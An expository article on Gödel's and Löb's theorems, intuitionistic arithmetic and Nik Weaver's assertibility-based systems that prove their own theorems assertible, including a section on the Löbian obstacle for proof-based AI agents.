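# Intuitionistic and assertibility-based formal systems that assert their own soundness

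## Why can a consistent formal system not affirm its own soundness?

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. It is sound if every statement it proves is true. Theorems that Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb published in 1931 and 1955 imply that a consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness, at least in its usual form. Intuitionistic and assertibility-based systems are attempts to recover some of what these theorems rule out, either by weakening the logic or by replacing truth with a less demanding notion. The mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) did both in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*. He added to arithmetic a predicate meaning "is assertible", reasoned about it without one of the laws of classical logic, and showed that the enlarged system proves that all its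 own theorems are assertible. Part of his motive was a puzzle about artificial agents that may act only on what they have proved.

### How arithmetic can describe proofs

A formal system may have infinitely many axioms, but there must be a mechanical procedure for deciding whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step in a proof obeys the rules. A computer can therefore check any purported proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so its theorems carry no information.

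The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms govern addition, multiplication and the successor operation, which leads from each number to the next. They also include an induction axiom for every formula φ:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x + 1)) → ∀x φ(x)

If 0 has a property, and the number after any number with that property also has it, then every number has it.

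On its face, PA can express only facts about numbers. Gödel got around this by coding formulas as numbers. One simple code gives the symbols 0, = and ′ (for successor) the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and uses these as exponents on successive primes. The false equation 0 = 0′ (that is, 0 = 1) then has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ × 7³ = 30,870, and factorising 30,870 recovers the equation. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, so it too has a code. The details of the code matter little as long as one can pass mechanically from expression to number and back, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains. Operations on sentences, such as negation, then become functions on numbers.

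Because checking a proof is mechanical, there is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p is the code of a correct proof of the formula with code x. For any particular numbers p and x, PA either proves or refutes Proof(p, x). Prov(A) is the statement that *some* number p codes a proof of A. Prov always refers to provability in a particular system, and a subscript shows which one where this is unclear.

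If A has a proof, PA can prove Prov(A) by verifying the code of that proof. If A has no proof, PA can prove of each number that it does not code a proof of A, but it does not follow that PA can prove that no number does. Prov(A) is the statement that a number with a certain complicated arithmetical property exists, so a further principle is needed to get from Prov(A) to A.

### Three ways to affirm soundness

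The connecting principle is soundness, and there is more than one way to write it down. Let S be any formal system that contains PA. The most direct way is case by case, with one statement for each sentence A of the language:

Prov(A) → A

This is the soundness schema, also called the reflection schema, an infinite list of statements. Affirming the soundness of S in this sense means proving every statement on the list.

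One would prefer to say it once: everything S proves is true. But that sentence contains the word "true", and it needs a predicate T that applies to the codes of sentences. With such a predicate the claim becomes

∀x(Prov(x) → T(x))

Logicians call this the Global Reflection Principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth*, the principle is vacuous unless T obeys suitable axioms, since otherwise T could be any predicate. Given natural axioms for the truth of arithmetical sentences, one can prove the principle for PA, but the proof is carried out in a larger theory whose language includes T.

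Consistency is the weakest of the three. Let ⊥ be the false statement 0 = 1, and let "not A" abbreviate A → ⊥. The instance of the schema for ⊥ is Prov(⊥) → ⊥, which is the statement that S does not prove 0 = 1, written Con(S). Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods, and Gödel's theorem gives an example.

### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system S that contains elementary arithmetic does not prove Con(S), the statement that S is consistent. Adding the false axiom that PA is inconsistent to PA therefore produces a consistent system, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA. So an agent that somehow knew its own system was consistent would not thereby know that its conclusions were true.

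The theorem limits what S can prove. It gives no reason to doubt that S is consistent, and it does not rule out proving this by other means. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond PA. One can also add the soundness schema for PA to PA as new axioms. The resulting system is stronger and has its own soundness schema, which one can add in turn, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* notes that logicians have continued this process into the transfinite. Each system in the series affirms the soundness of the ones before it, but not its own.

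The second theorem is also sensitive to how one writes Prov. J. Barkley Rosser devised an alternative in 1936, roughly "there is a proof of A, and no proof of not-A has a smaller code". For a consistent system this picks out exactly the same theorems as the ordinary predicate, and yet the system can prove its "consistency" in Rosser's sense. The theorem needs a predicate that behaves like provability in ways the system itself can verify. Löb isolated three such conditions, now known as the derivability conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them for PA, and they read the same for S, where "S ⊢ A" means that S proves A:

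- If S ⊢ A, then S ⊢ Prov(A). Whatever S proves, S also proves to be provable.
- S ⊢ Prov(A → B) → (Prov(A) → Prov(B)). S proves that its theorems are closed under modus ponens, the rule that leads from A and A → B to B.
- S ⊢ Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)). S proves that whatever is provable is provably provable.

The first condition is a fact about the theorems of S. It differs from the implication A → Prov(A), which S does not prove in general. The list does not include the converse, Prov(A) → A.

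How much of the converse can S prove? Leon Henkin raised a related question in 1952, when he asked about a sentence that asserts its own provability, and Löb's reply turned out to settle the matter completely. Löb's theorem is the following equivalence:

S ⊢ Prov(A) → A if and only if S ⊢ A

If S proves A, then it trivially proves that the provability of A implies A, since it proves that anything implies A. More surprisingly, S can prove that the provability of A implies A only if it proves A. S can also prove that it is subject to this limit: S ⊢ Prov(Prov(A) → A) → Prov(A).

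According to Goodstein's theorem, certain sequences of numbers all eventually reach 0. Mathematicians have proved the theorem, but PA cannot prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore cannot prove "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds", even though that conditional is true. Setting A = ⊥ in Löb's theorem gives Gödel's second theorem. A consistent S does not prove ⊥, so it does not prove Prov(⊥) → ⊥, which is Con(S).

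### Why a truth predicate does not fill the gap

Perhaps the schema is simply the wrong instrument, and S would do better with a truth predicate of its own and a single general statement. Alfred Tarski's work on truth from the 1930s shows what goes wrong. He required of any adequate truth predicate that it yield, for each sentence A of the language in question,

T(A) ↔ A

Suppose that the language contains its own truth predicate and that S proves all these equivalences. Arithmetic allows a form of self-reference, in which for any formula with one free variable there is a sentence that S proves equivalent to that formula applied to the sentence's own code. Taking the formula ¬T(x) gives a sentence L, a formal version of the liar paradox, for which S proves L ↔ ¬T(L). S also proves T(L) ↔ L, so it proves T(L) equivalent to its own negation and is inconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia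 of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, Tarski concluded that a truth definition for a language belongs in a metalanguage, a separate and essentially stronger language used to talk about the first.

A truth predicate for the old language alone is harmless, and it lets the enlarged system prove that the old one is sound. But the enlarged system has new theorems, some of them proved using the truth predicate, and the soundness statement does not cover them. Weaver considers a compromise in the style of the philosopher Saul Kripke, a predicate that applies to some but not all of the sentences in which it occurs. He argues that this would also fail, because Löb's theorem applies to any consistent enlargement of S, whatever its vocabulary.

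Let S⁺ be an enlarged system with a predicate T. Suppose S⁺ proves that T applies to all theorems of S⁺, and also proves T(A) → A for every sentence A. Then S⁺ proves Prov(A) → A for every A, where Prov means provability in S⁺. By Löb's theorem, every A is then a theorem, including ⊥. A consistent system therefore cannot prove both the general statement that its theorems have the property T and every instance of T(A) → A. The argument does not rule out proving the general statement alone, but it is unclear how useful that would be.

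### An agent that may act only on proof

These limits are a familiar inconvenience for most mathematicians, who trust PA without needing a proof in PA that it is sound. The limits matter more for a machine whose trust has to take the form of a proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who work on the theory of safe artificial intelligence, examined such a machine in 2013, and Weaver uses their example. The agent, M, reasons within S. Its designers allow it to perform a particular action only after it has proved a statement A, which is a licence for the action. For example, A could be the statement that a given control program never issues a dangerous command, and the action could be to start the program. This statement can be expressed in arithmetic, since programs and their runs also have codes.

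Now suppose M learns, from a source it has every reason to trust, that S contains a proof of A. M now has Prov(A), but it needs A in order to act. To get from Prov(A) to A, it needs Prov(A) → A, which S does not provide as a general principle. M can still ask for the proof and check it line by line, after which it has proved A for itself and may act. But it already knows that the check will succeed, and the proof may be far too long to go through.

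In this case S does prove A, so it also proves Prov(A) → A by the trivial half of Löb's theorem. This is of little help, because the obvious proof of the conditional goes through a proof of A, and the argument for the other half of Löb's theorem shows how to convert any proof of the conditional into a proof of A. M therefore cannot count on the conditional being easier to prove than A itself.

This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle. An agent that reasons within S cannot, in general, infer a statement from the knowledge that S proves it. Weaver describes four situations in which this prevents M from proceeding. The name comes from work on agents that build other agents, and LessWrong's *tiling agents* defines the obstacle as the inability to prove formally that the conclusions of one's successors will be true. The obstacle is the same whether the proof comes from a successor, an assistant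 or M's own earlier work.

The obstacle applies to agents that require formal proof before acting, not to machine reasoning in general. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and their own results are for agents that maximise expected utility. For a proof-based agent, replacing S with a stronger system recreates the problem in the new system. If the designers add the soundness schema for S to M's axioms, M can act on learning that S proves A, but it then reasons in a new system and cannot treat that system's theorems in the same way.

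The remaining options are to change the logic or to change what the agent affirms. The change of logic considered here restricts the law of excluded middle, "A or not A". Classical logic accepts this law for every statement, but intuitionistic logic does not, because it lets us assert a statement only when we have a proof of it. This change may not be enough on its own, since Gödel's theorems also hold for systems with intuitionistic logic. The other option is to affirm soundness in terms of warranted assertion instead of truth. Here □A means "A is assertible", that is, there is a warrant that rationally compels us to affirm A. A system could then prove ∀x(Prov(x) → □(x)), that all its theorems are assertible, and the argument from Löb's theorem fails as long as the system does not also contain □A → A for every A.

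## Does giving up the law of excluded middle help by itself?

Giving up the law of excluded middle does not help by itself, because the proof of Löb's theorem never uses it. One might hope it would help because a system with a weaker logic has fewer theorems, so the claim that all of them are true seems more modest and perhaps easier for the system to prove. Many paradoxes of self-reference also rely on excluded middle, often by starting from the assumption that a sentence is either true or not true.

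### What an intuitionistic proof must supply

Classical logic explains "or", "if" and "there is" by saying when statements that contain them are true. Around 1930 Arend Heyting and Andrey Kolmogorov explained them instead by what a proof of such a statement must supply:

- A proof of "A and B" consists of a proof of A together with a proof of B.
- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of A or a proof of B.
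- A proof of A → B is a procedure that converts any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "there is an x such that A(x)" consists of a particular object n and a proof of A(n).
- A proof of "for every x, A(x)" is a procedure that yields a proof of A(n) for each n.

"Not A" abbreviates A → ⊥, so a proof of "not A" is a procedure that converts any proof of A into a proof of 0 = 1. Here "proof" means an argument that establishes its conclusion, not a derivation in a particular formal system.

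Read this way, excluded middle is the very strong claim that every statement has either a proof or a refutation. Weaver (2010), in *Intuitionism and the Liar Paradox*, illustrates the difficulty with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. To affirm that the conjecture has a definite truth value, an intuitionist would need a proof, a counterexample, or at least a procedure guaranteed to stop and deliver one of the two. A single even number, such as 100, poses no such difficulty, because one can check every pair of smaller numbers. Intuitionists can therefore still use excluded middle wherever a finite computation settles the question.

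Intuitionistic logic proves that no instance of the law of excluded middle is refutable, so giving up the law does not mean denying it. Suppose someone could refute "A or not A". Any proof of A would prove "A or not A", so it would lead to a contradiction, and this fact is a proof of "not A". But a proof of "not A" also proves "A or not A", which contradicts the supposition. The logic lacks the step from "not not A" to A. An intuitionist may conclude "not A" when A leads to a contradiction, because that is what "not A" means, but when "not A" leads to a contradiction she may conclude only "not not A".

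Weaver sets out the rules as three systems of increasing strength. Minimal logic has the basic rules for "and", "or" and "if". Intuitionistic logic adds the principle that anything follows from a contradiction, and classical logic adds excluded middle on top of that. Löb's theorem turns out to need only three rules, all of them in minimal logic:

- *Modus ponens*: from A and A → B, infer B.
- *Conditional proof*: having derived B from the assumption A, infer A → B.
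- *Simplification*: from "A and B", infer either part.

### Löb's theorem, line by line

Löb's theorem is usually stated for provability, but its proof uses very few properties of provability. Let S be a system that contains basic arithmetic, and let P be any predicate that applies to codes of sentences. P(A) means that P applies to the code of A. Suppose that P meets the three derivability conditions: *necessitation* (if S ⊢ A, then S ⊢ P(A)), *distribution* (S ⊢ P(A → B) → (P(A) → P(B))) and *iteration* (S ⊢ P(A) → P(P(A))). Then, for any sentence A, if S proves P(A) → A, S also proves A. Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, credits necessitation and distribution to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, and iteration to Löb.

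The proof needs a sentence ψ that S proves equivalent to "if P(ψ), then A". The construction that gives the formal liar also gives ψ. Let F(x) be the formula P(x) → A, and let sub(n) be the code of the sentence formed by replacing the free variable in the formula with code n by the number n. Let m be the code of the formula F(sub(x)), and let ψ be the sentence F(sub(m)). Then sub(m) is the code of ψ. S can prove this by calculation, so it proves that ψ is equivalent to F applied to the code of ψ, which is P(ψ) → A. The construction uses only computation and does not require excluded middle.

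Every statement in the table below is a theorem of S.

| Line | Statement | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (P(ψ) → A) | Simplification, from the equivalence for ψ |
| 2 | (P(ψ) → A) → ψ | Simplification, from the equivalence for ψ |
| 3 | P(ψ → (P(ψ) → A)) | Necessitation, from 1 |
| 4 | P(ψ) → P(P(ψ) → A) | Distribution and modus ponens, from 3 |
| 5 | P(P(ψ) → A) → (P(P(ψ)) → P(A)) | Distribution |
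| 6 | P(ψ) → P(P(ψ)) | Iteration |
| 7 | P(ψ) → P(A) | Modus ponens and conditional proof, from 4, 5 and 6 |
| 8 | P(A) → A | Hypothesis of the theorem |
| 9 | P(ψ) → A | Modus ponens and conditional proof, from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | Modus ponens, from 2 and 9 |
| 11 | P(ψ) | Necessitation, from 10 |
| 12 | A | Modus ponens, from 9 and 11 |

Line 7 combines a few steps. If we assume P(ψ), then line 4 gives P(P(ψ) → A) and line 6 gives P(P(ψ)), so line 5 gives P(A). Conditional proof then removes the assumption and gives P(ψ) → P(A).

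If P is provability, then S proves that any proof of ψ would yield a proof of A (line 7). If S also proves that the provability of A implies A, then it proves that the provability of ψ implies A (line 9). This conclusion is equivalent to ψ, so S proves ψ. S therefore proves that ψ is provable, and A follows. Necessitation applies only to theorems, so line 11 requires S to prove the hypothesis P(A) → A rather than assume it temporarily.

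The proof never splits into the cases "A" and "not A", and never infers B from "not not B". It also does not need the principle that anything follows from a contradiction, so it would still work if that principle were removed too.

The theorem also applies when P means something other than provability in S. In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Schwarz applies it to belief, taking P(A) to mean that PA can derive A from a certain person's beliefs. If a computer could list those beliefs, and they are consistent with PA, then P meets the three conditions for the system consisting of everything that follows from the beliefs. That system therefore contains "if A follows from my beliefs, then A" only where it already contains A. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, makes a similar point about the standard logics of knowledge, which have the axiom "if the agent knows A, then A".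 Together with Löb's theorem, this axiom implies that the agent knows every statement. These logics avoid this result only if their languages contain no sentence like ψ, and Ahrenbach argues that this restriction makes them unsuitable for agents who can reason about self-referential sentences. Weaver's predicate □ also meets the three conditions.

### Heyting arithmetic

We can test this with Heyting arithmetic (HA), which has the same axioms as PA but uses intuitionistic logic. Adding "A or not A" for every arithmetical formula A gives PA, which is how *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (Visser and Zoethout, 2018) defines PA. The paper's results imply that provability in HA meets all three derivability conditions and that HA proves the equivalences needed for sentences like ψ. Löb's theorem therefore holds for HA as it does for PA, and Gödel's second theorem follows as before.

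For some statements about provability, HA does not prove excluded middle. It proves "p codes a proof of A, or it does not" for any given p, but Prov(A) is the statement that some such p exists, with no bound on p. HA does not even prove "HA is inconsistent or HA is consistent", because whenever it proves a statement "A or B", it also proves A or proves B. It cannot prove its own inconsistency, because its theorems are true, and Gödel's theorem prevents it from proving its consistency. Gödel's limit therefore still applies to HA, even though HA lacks excluded middle for some of the statements involved.

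The consistency of HA is also no weaker a claim than the consistency of PA, and no easier to establish. Gödel and Gentzen found in 1933 that one can mechanically convert any proof of 0 = 1 in PA into a proof of 0 = 1 in HA, so if HA is consistent, PA is too.

Visser and Zoethout also state a form of Löb's theorem for two systems. If U is part of a larger system T, and U proves "if T proves A, then A", then U already proves A. The table above covers this case, with U as the system and provability in T as the predicate. An agent that reasoned in HA could therefore not adopt the conclusions of a colleague who reasons in PA unless it could already prove them.

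The change of logic does have some effect on what a system can prove about its own proofs. Logicians call the general laws of this kind the system's provability logic. For PA, Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that the derivability conditions and Löb's theorem describe them completely. HA obeys further laws. *On the Provability Logic of HA* (2022) cites a result of Daniel Leivant from 1979, by which HA proves the following about itself:

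Prov(B ∨ C) → Prov(Prov(B) ∨ C)

PA does not obey Leivant's law. It proves "PA is consistent or PA is inconsistent", so by Leivant's law it would also prove "PA proves its own consistency, or PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's theorem, which PA can itself prove, both alternatives imply that PA is inconsistent, so PA would prove its own inconsistency, which is false. The full provability logic of HA remained unknown for decades. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) cites a preprint by Mojtaba Mojtahedi that announces a solution. The same survey confirms that Löb's theorem, the law that causes the problem, also holds for HA. Giving up excluded middle therefore adds laws but does not remove Löb's theorem.

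### The Kreisel–Goodman paradox

HA concerns formal proofs, whereas the intuitionistic explanation of "or" and "if" concerns informal proofs. A system that reasoned directly about informal proofs might be able to affirm that they are all correct, but constructive mathematicians tried something close to this in the 1960s and ran into a contradiction.

Georg Kreisel, and after him Nicolas Goodman, developed a "theory of constructions" whose objects are proofs and procedures that operate on proofs. They wanted to turn the informal explanations of the logical words into exact definitions, and so give intuitionistic logic a foundation of its own. The most natural version of the theory makes these assumptions:

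- *Decidability*: for any p and A, p definitely either is or is not a proof of A.
- *Self-application*: one may apply a construction to any construction, including itself. This makes self-referential statements possible.
- *Reflection*: if p proves A, then A.
- *Internalisation*: whenever the theory proves A, there is a construction that proves A.

Each is plausible on the intended meaning of "proof". Decidability, for example, expresses the idea that one can recognise a proof when one sees it. But self-application yields a statement D equivalent to "no construction proves D", and the contradiction then takes three steps:

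1. Suppose that p proves D. By reflection, D holds, so no construction proves D, and in particular p does not. Hence p does not prove D.
2. Since p was arbitrary, no construction proves D. This is equivalent to D, so the theory has now proved D.
3. By internalisation, some construction c proves D. By the first step, c does not prove D.

D is the sentence ψ from the proof of Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of A, since "if ψ is provable, then ⊥" means that ψ is not provable. Reflection gives the hypothesis of Löb's theorem for every statement, and internalisation corresponds to necessitation.

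Decidability plays only a limited role in the paradox, although it is the assumption that looks most like excluded middle and so the natural one for an intuitionist to give up. Goodman's theory had no symbols for "not" or "if", only equations between terms, and a term for "p proves D" might have had no value. Decidability rules this out, so the first step can conclude that the value is "false". In a language with intuitionistic negation, the first step doesn't need decidability. Weaver points out that "This sentence is not provable", with "provable" understood informally, leads to a contradiction by purely intuitionistic reasoning.

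Goodman's solution was to arrange constructions in levels. Each level contains the proofs about objects of the level below, and "p proves A" always refers to a particular level. *Predicativity and parametric polymorphism of Brouwerian implication* (2017) explains that he adapted Kreisel's theory in this way to avoid a circularity in the meaning of "if". A proof of A → B must work on every proof of A, including any that use the proof of A → B itself. The levels also block the paradox. For each level, one can form the statement "no construction at this level proves this statement". One can prove it, but only by reasoning about the whole level, so the proof belongs one level up. As with Tarski's metalanguages, one can vouch for the reasoning at each level only from a higher one, so the levels don't help an agent that wants to trust its own current reasoning.

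Kurokawa and Walter Dean have tried to revive the theory. In *On the interpretation of HPC in the Kreisel-Goodman Theory of Constructions*, Kurokawa (2015) describes a plan to build a system that can interpret intuitionistic predicate logic and then extend it to interpret HA. Their diagnosis of the paradox differs from Goodman's. They would keep decidability and reflection, and look for a principled restriction on internalisation. They are especially doubtful about applying internalisation to arguments that generalise over all proofs, as the second step above does. They left open whether such a restricted theory is consistent and strong enough for its purpose.

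Schwarz discusses a parallel paradox about knowledge, which starts from a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence". He finds that the easiest way to block it is to deny that one can always come to know a statement by deducing it from known premises. This would be awkward for an agent that acts on what it has proved, because it would have a new problem if it could derive a statement but could not count the derivation as a proof.

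Weaver instead gives up reflection, which in the notation of assertibility is Release, the scheme □A → A. He thinks intuitionists were wrong to assume that the validity of informal proofs is decidable, because no finite procedure infallibly determines whether an informal argument is valid. If it is not settled in advance which arguments are valid, one cannot justify a new axiom by assuming that all proofs are correct, since some of those proofs may use that axiom. The justification for reflection also assumes that all proofs are correct, so it has the same problem.

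Without Release, a system can still prove that its theorems are assertible, but it can no longer use this to prove that they are true. This is the decisive change, but the logic must change too, because excluded middle for statements about □ would let the system use a liar sentence for assertibility to prove that a falsehood is assertible (□⊥). In arithmetic itself, intuitionistic logic does not avoid Löb's theorem, and Weaver's 2013 system keeps excluded middle there by including every arithmetical instance of the law as an axiom.

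## What is assertibility, and which laws does it obey?

A statement is assertible if there is a warrant that rationally compels us to affirm it, and the warrant for a mathematical statement is a proof. Weaver means informal proofs, so □A ("A is assertible") differs from Prov(A), which concerns derivations in one system. The laws for □ come from asking what a proof of each kind of statement must contain. Weaver rejects release, the scheme □A → A, although it looks like the most obvious law.

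### Proof outside any formal system

Weaver argued in 2010 that we cannot simply identify proof with derivation in a strong formal system such as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with choice (ZFC), the generally accepted axiom system for mathematics. If we know that the axioms of ZFC are valid, we have a compelling argument that ZFC is consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot derive this conclusion. If we do not know that the axioms are valid, a derivation from them does not compel us to accept anything. The same dilemma arises for every other formal system.

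The philosopher Michael Dummett called concepts like this "indefinitely extensible": given any definite collection of things that fall under the concept, one can always find another outside it. Weaver thinks that proof is even more open-ended. Dummett assumed that we can decide whether a given thing falls under the concept, whereas the status of a purported proof may remain open until we decide whether to accept some principle it uses. Weaver calls concepts like proof "heuristic".

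He has worked on this notion since 2009, and his description of it has changed. In *Constructive truth and circularity* (2009) he called it constructive truth and equated it with having a proof. In *The semantic conception of proof* (2011) he described a proof as a piece of text that compels rational acceptance of its conclusion. In the 2013 paper he called a statement assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. His book *Truth and Assertibility* followed in 2015. In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) he calls a sentence assertible "if we can be rationally compelled to affirm it". His laws have always included Capture, the scheme A → □A, but never Release.

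### A statement and the claim that it is provable

In the traditional intuitionistic explanation, a proof of "for every x, A(x)" is a procedure that yields a proof of A(n) for each n. Weaver found a counterexample in Fermat's last theorem. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3 satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A computer program can take any four such numbers, calculate both sides of the equation step by step, and check digit by digit that they differ. Because the theorem is true, the program produces a proof of every case. The traditional explanation therefore counts this trivial program as a proof of the theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove.

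One could also require us to recognise that the program always succeeds. Weaver objects that this recognition establishes only that every case is provable. To conclude that every case holds, we would need Release, the principle that whatever is provable holds. He thinks that constructive mathematicians have often confused statements about numbers, such as "there are infinitely many primes", with statements about proofs, such as "we can prove that there are infinitely many primes".

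He therefore requires a proof of "for every x, A(x)" to be a single argument that compels us to accept A(a) for every object a. Similarly, a proof of A → B is an argument that compels us to accept B once we grant A. More exactly, p proves A → B if every proof that contains p and proves A also proves B. He had changed his mind since 2009, when he explained A → B in terms of a construction that converts proofs of A into proofs of B.

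### The laws for □

Weaver makes a few assumptions about proofs. They are written objects, and for any two proofs there is a third that contains both. A proof may contain irrelevant material, so adding something to a proof of A leaves it a proof of A. Finally, if p proves A, we must in principle be able to recognise that it does.

□A means that some p proves A. The 2013 paper gives the following laws for all sentences of the language, including those that contain □.

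| Law | Justification |
|---|---|
| □(A ∨ B) ↔ □A ∨ □B | A proof of "A or B" is a proof of A or a proof of B. |
| □(A ∧ B) ↔ □A ∧ □B | A proof of "A and B" proves both parts, and one can combine separate proofs of A and B. |
| ∃n □A(n) → □∃n A(n) | A proof of A(n) for a particular n also proves that there is such a number. |
| □∀n A(n) ↔ ∀n □A(n) | A proof of the general statement proves each case, and one can combine proofs of all the cases if proofs may be infinite. |
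| □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | Adding a proof of A to a proof of A → B gives a proof of B. |
| A → □A (Capture) | A proof of A is recognisable as one, so it also proves that A has a proof. |

These laws imply the three derivability conditions for □. Distribution is the law for "if". Capture gives necessitation because it lets us infer □A from a theorem A. Replacing A with □A in capture gives iteration.

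For "there is", Weaver accepts the step from ∃n □A(n) to □∃n A(n) but not the converse, because the converse assumes that proofs are sound. Suppose we have proved □∃n A(n), so that we have described some p and shown that p proves ∃n A(n). Then p describes a construction and proves that it produces a particular object satisfying A. To find that object, we would have to carry out the construction and rely on p's proof that it works, which assumes that p is sound. The problem does not arise for "or", because a proof of "A or B" is already a proof of one of them, with no construction to carry out.

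The law for "all" holds in both directions only because Weaver allows infinitely long proofs. Suppose that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on each have a proof. These proofs may have nothing in common, so there may be no finite proof that covers every case. If proofs can be infinitely long, we can combine them all into one. For the natural numbers, a countably infinite proof is enough. Weaver suggests allowing proofs as large as any set, so that the law holds whenever the variable ranges over a set. It does not hold when the variable ranges over all sets, because there are too many of them to form a set.

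In the Fermat example, the program is not a proof of the theorem, because we can have the program without knowing that all its runs will end with unequal numbers. The complete infinite record of its runs, however, would be a proof in Weaver's sense, because it contains a verification of every case.

Capture depends on the assumption that proofs are recognisable. Weaver argues that if we do not realise that we have proved A, we have not proved it. We might still be unable to decide whether any given text is a proof, because we could recognise every proof without being able to recognise every failed proof. Weaver (2011), in *Truth and the liar paradox*, compares this with computer programs. If a program eventually stops, we can recognise this by running it, but no method decides for every program whether it stops.

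Weaver illustrates the difficulty with the sentence "No proof of this sentence has fewer than 1,000 characters". If a text of fewer than 1,000 characters proved the sentence, the sentence would be false despite having a proof, so it seems that no such text proves it. But this argument has fewer than 1,000 characters, and its conclusion is the sentence. If the argument is a proof, the sentence is false, and if it is not, it is hard to say what is wrong with it. Weaver concludes that "p proves A" may not have a definite truth value in every case, so he does not assume excluded middle for statements about □.

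### Why Weaver rejects Release

A proof of □A → A would have to lead us from □A to A. If we have proved □A, we have described some p and given an argument q that p proves A. To get a proof of A, we would naturally discard q and present p. This works only if p is a proof of A, and our only evidence for that is q. We therefore need the principle that if we can prove "p proves A", then p does prove A. But this is Release itself, applied to the statement "p proves A", so the justification is circular.

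Readers of Weaver's early manuscripts objected that every rule of logic is circular in this way. For example, a proof of A may already have used the rule that leads from A to "A or B", so perhaps that rule also presupposes that all proofs are correct. Weaver replied with a test that replaces "proof" with the nonsense word "wixle", which may stand for any concept. If A has a wixle, then at least one of the statements A and B has a wixle. This is true whatever wixles are, so the rule does not depend on proofs being reliable. Release fails the test, because we cannot infer A from the existence of a wixle of A unless we know that wixles are reliable.

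This kind of circularity can make a theory inconsistent. Anyone who accepts PA can safely add the statement that PA is consistent. But let PA\* be PA together with the statement that PA\* itself is consistent, which we can write using Gödel's methods of self-reference. Since PA\* proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. Release would similarly state that all proofs are sound, including those that use Release.

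The Release rule is weaker than Release itself, □A → A. The rule lets us infer A once we have proved □A, so we rely only on the proof we have just given. We may not use it under a temporary assumption, since we could then assume □A, infer A, and obtain Release by conditional proof.

Weaver adopted the rule in 2011 but left it out in 2013, because it complicates the result that all theorems of the system are assertible. If a proof of A uses the rule k times, one can show only that A preceded by k + 1 boxes holds. He still thought the rule was justified, because we can first accept proofs that do not use it, then proofs that use it once, then twice, and so on. In 2025 he argued that, as a general principle, the rule has the same fault as Release, because it assumes that every compelling proof of □A supplies a legitimate proof of A. He now accepts it only in particular settings.

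### The assertible liar

The construction that gives the formal liar also gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible":

L ↔ ¬□L

Without Release, we can reason about L as follows:

1. Assume L. By the equivalence, ¬□L. By Capture, □L. This is a contradiction, so ¬L.
2. Applying Capture to ¬L gives □¬L.
3. Since L is false and equivalent to ¬□L, we also have ¬¬□L.

We have refuted L and shown that its negation is assertible. There is no contradiction, because we have not proved ¬□L, and intuitionistic logic does not let us infer □L from ¬¬□L.

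If we now add Release, we get □L → L. Since we have proved ¬L, we can infer ¬□L. But ¬□L is equivalent to L, so we have proved both L and ¬L.

The proof of ¬L used Capture, but Weaver gives a version of the argument that does not need Capture as an implication. It is essentially the Kreisel–Goodman paradox with L in place of D. Using Release, we can prove L without assumptions, so L is assertible, which contradicts L because L is equivalent to ¬□L. Inferring that L is assertible requires only the principle that a statement is assertible once we have proved it, which is hard to dispute. Restricting Release to obvious falsehoods would not help either. Since □¬L holds, □L would make 0 = 1 assertible, so even the single instance □⊥ → ⊥ would give ¬□L and bring back the contradiction.

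Excluded middle for □L has a milder effect. If □L holds, then together with □¬L it gives □⊥. If ¬□L holds, then so does L, which contradicts ¬L, and anything follows from a contradiction, including □⊥. In both cases a falsehood is assertible, which is not yet a contradiction but is a good reason to do without excluded middle here.

We can show that the laws without Release are consistent by counting every sentence as assertible. All the laws in the table then hold, L is false, □L and □¬L are both true, and 0 = 1 is still false. But □(0 = 1) is true in this interpretation, so the interpretation does not show that the laws never lead us to call a falsehood assertible. Weaver proved this stronger result for a propositional system that has the Release rule and any finite number of sentences that refer to one another's provability. The system does not prove 0 = 1, so by the Release rule it does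 not prove □(0 = 1) or □□(0 = 1) either.

### Does a perfect warrant guarantee truth?

Weaver's book seems to have attracted little published criticism. *Monatshefte für Mathematik* published a review, *Book review of: N. Weaver, Truth and assertibility*, in 2018. In *The liar paradox is a real problem*, Weaver (2017) complained that potential readers dismissed the book after its opening pages on the liar paradox. His account is still open to several objections, some of which he discusses.

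The most immediate reason to accept Release is that a perfect justification for a false statement seems impossible. If an argument has a false conclusion, something must be wrong with it, so it is not a perfect justification. On this view, Release is part of what "assertible" means, and someone who rejects it means something else by the word.

Weaver replied in 2011 that we cannot build truth into the definition of proof. To require that proofs have only true conclusions, we would need a notion of truth that applies to all statements, including those about proof. But statements about proof have no settled meaning until we have defined proof, so we cannot use this notion of truth in the definition.

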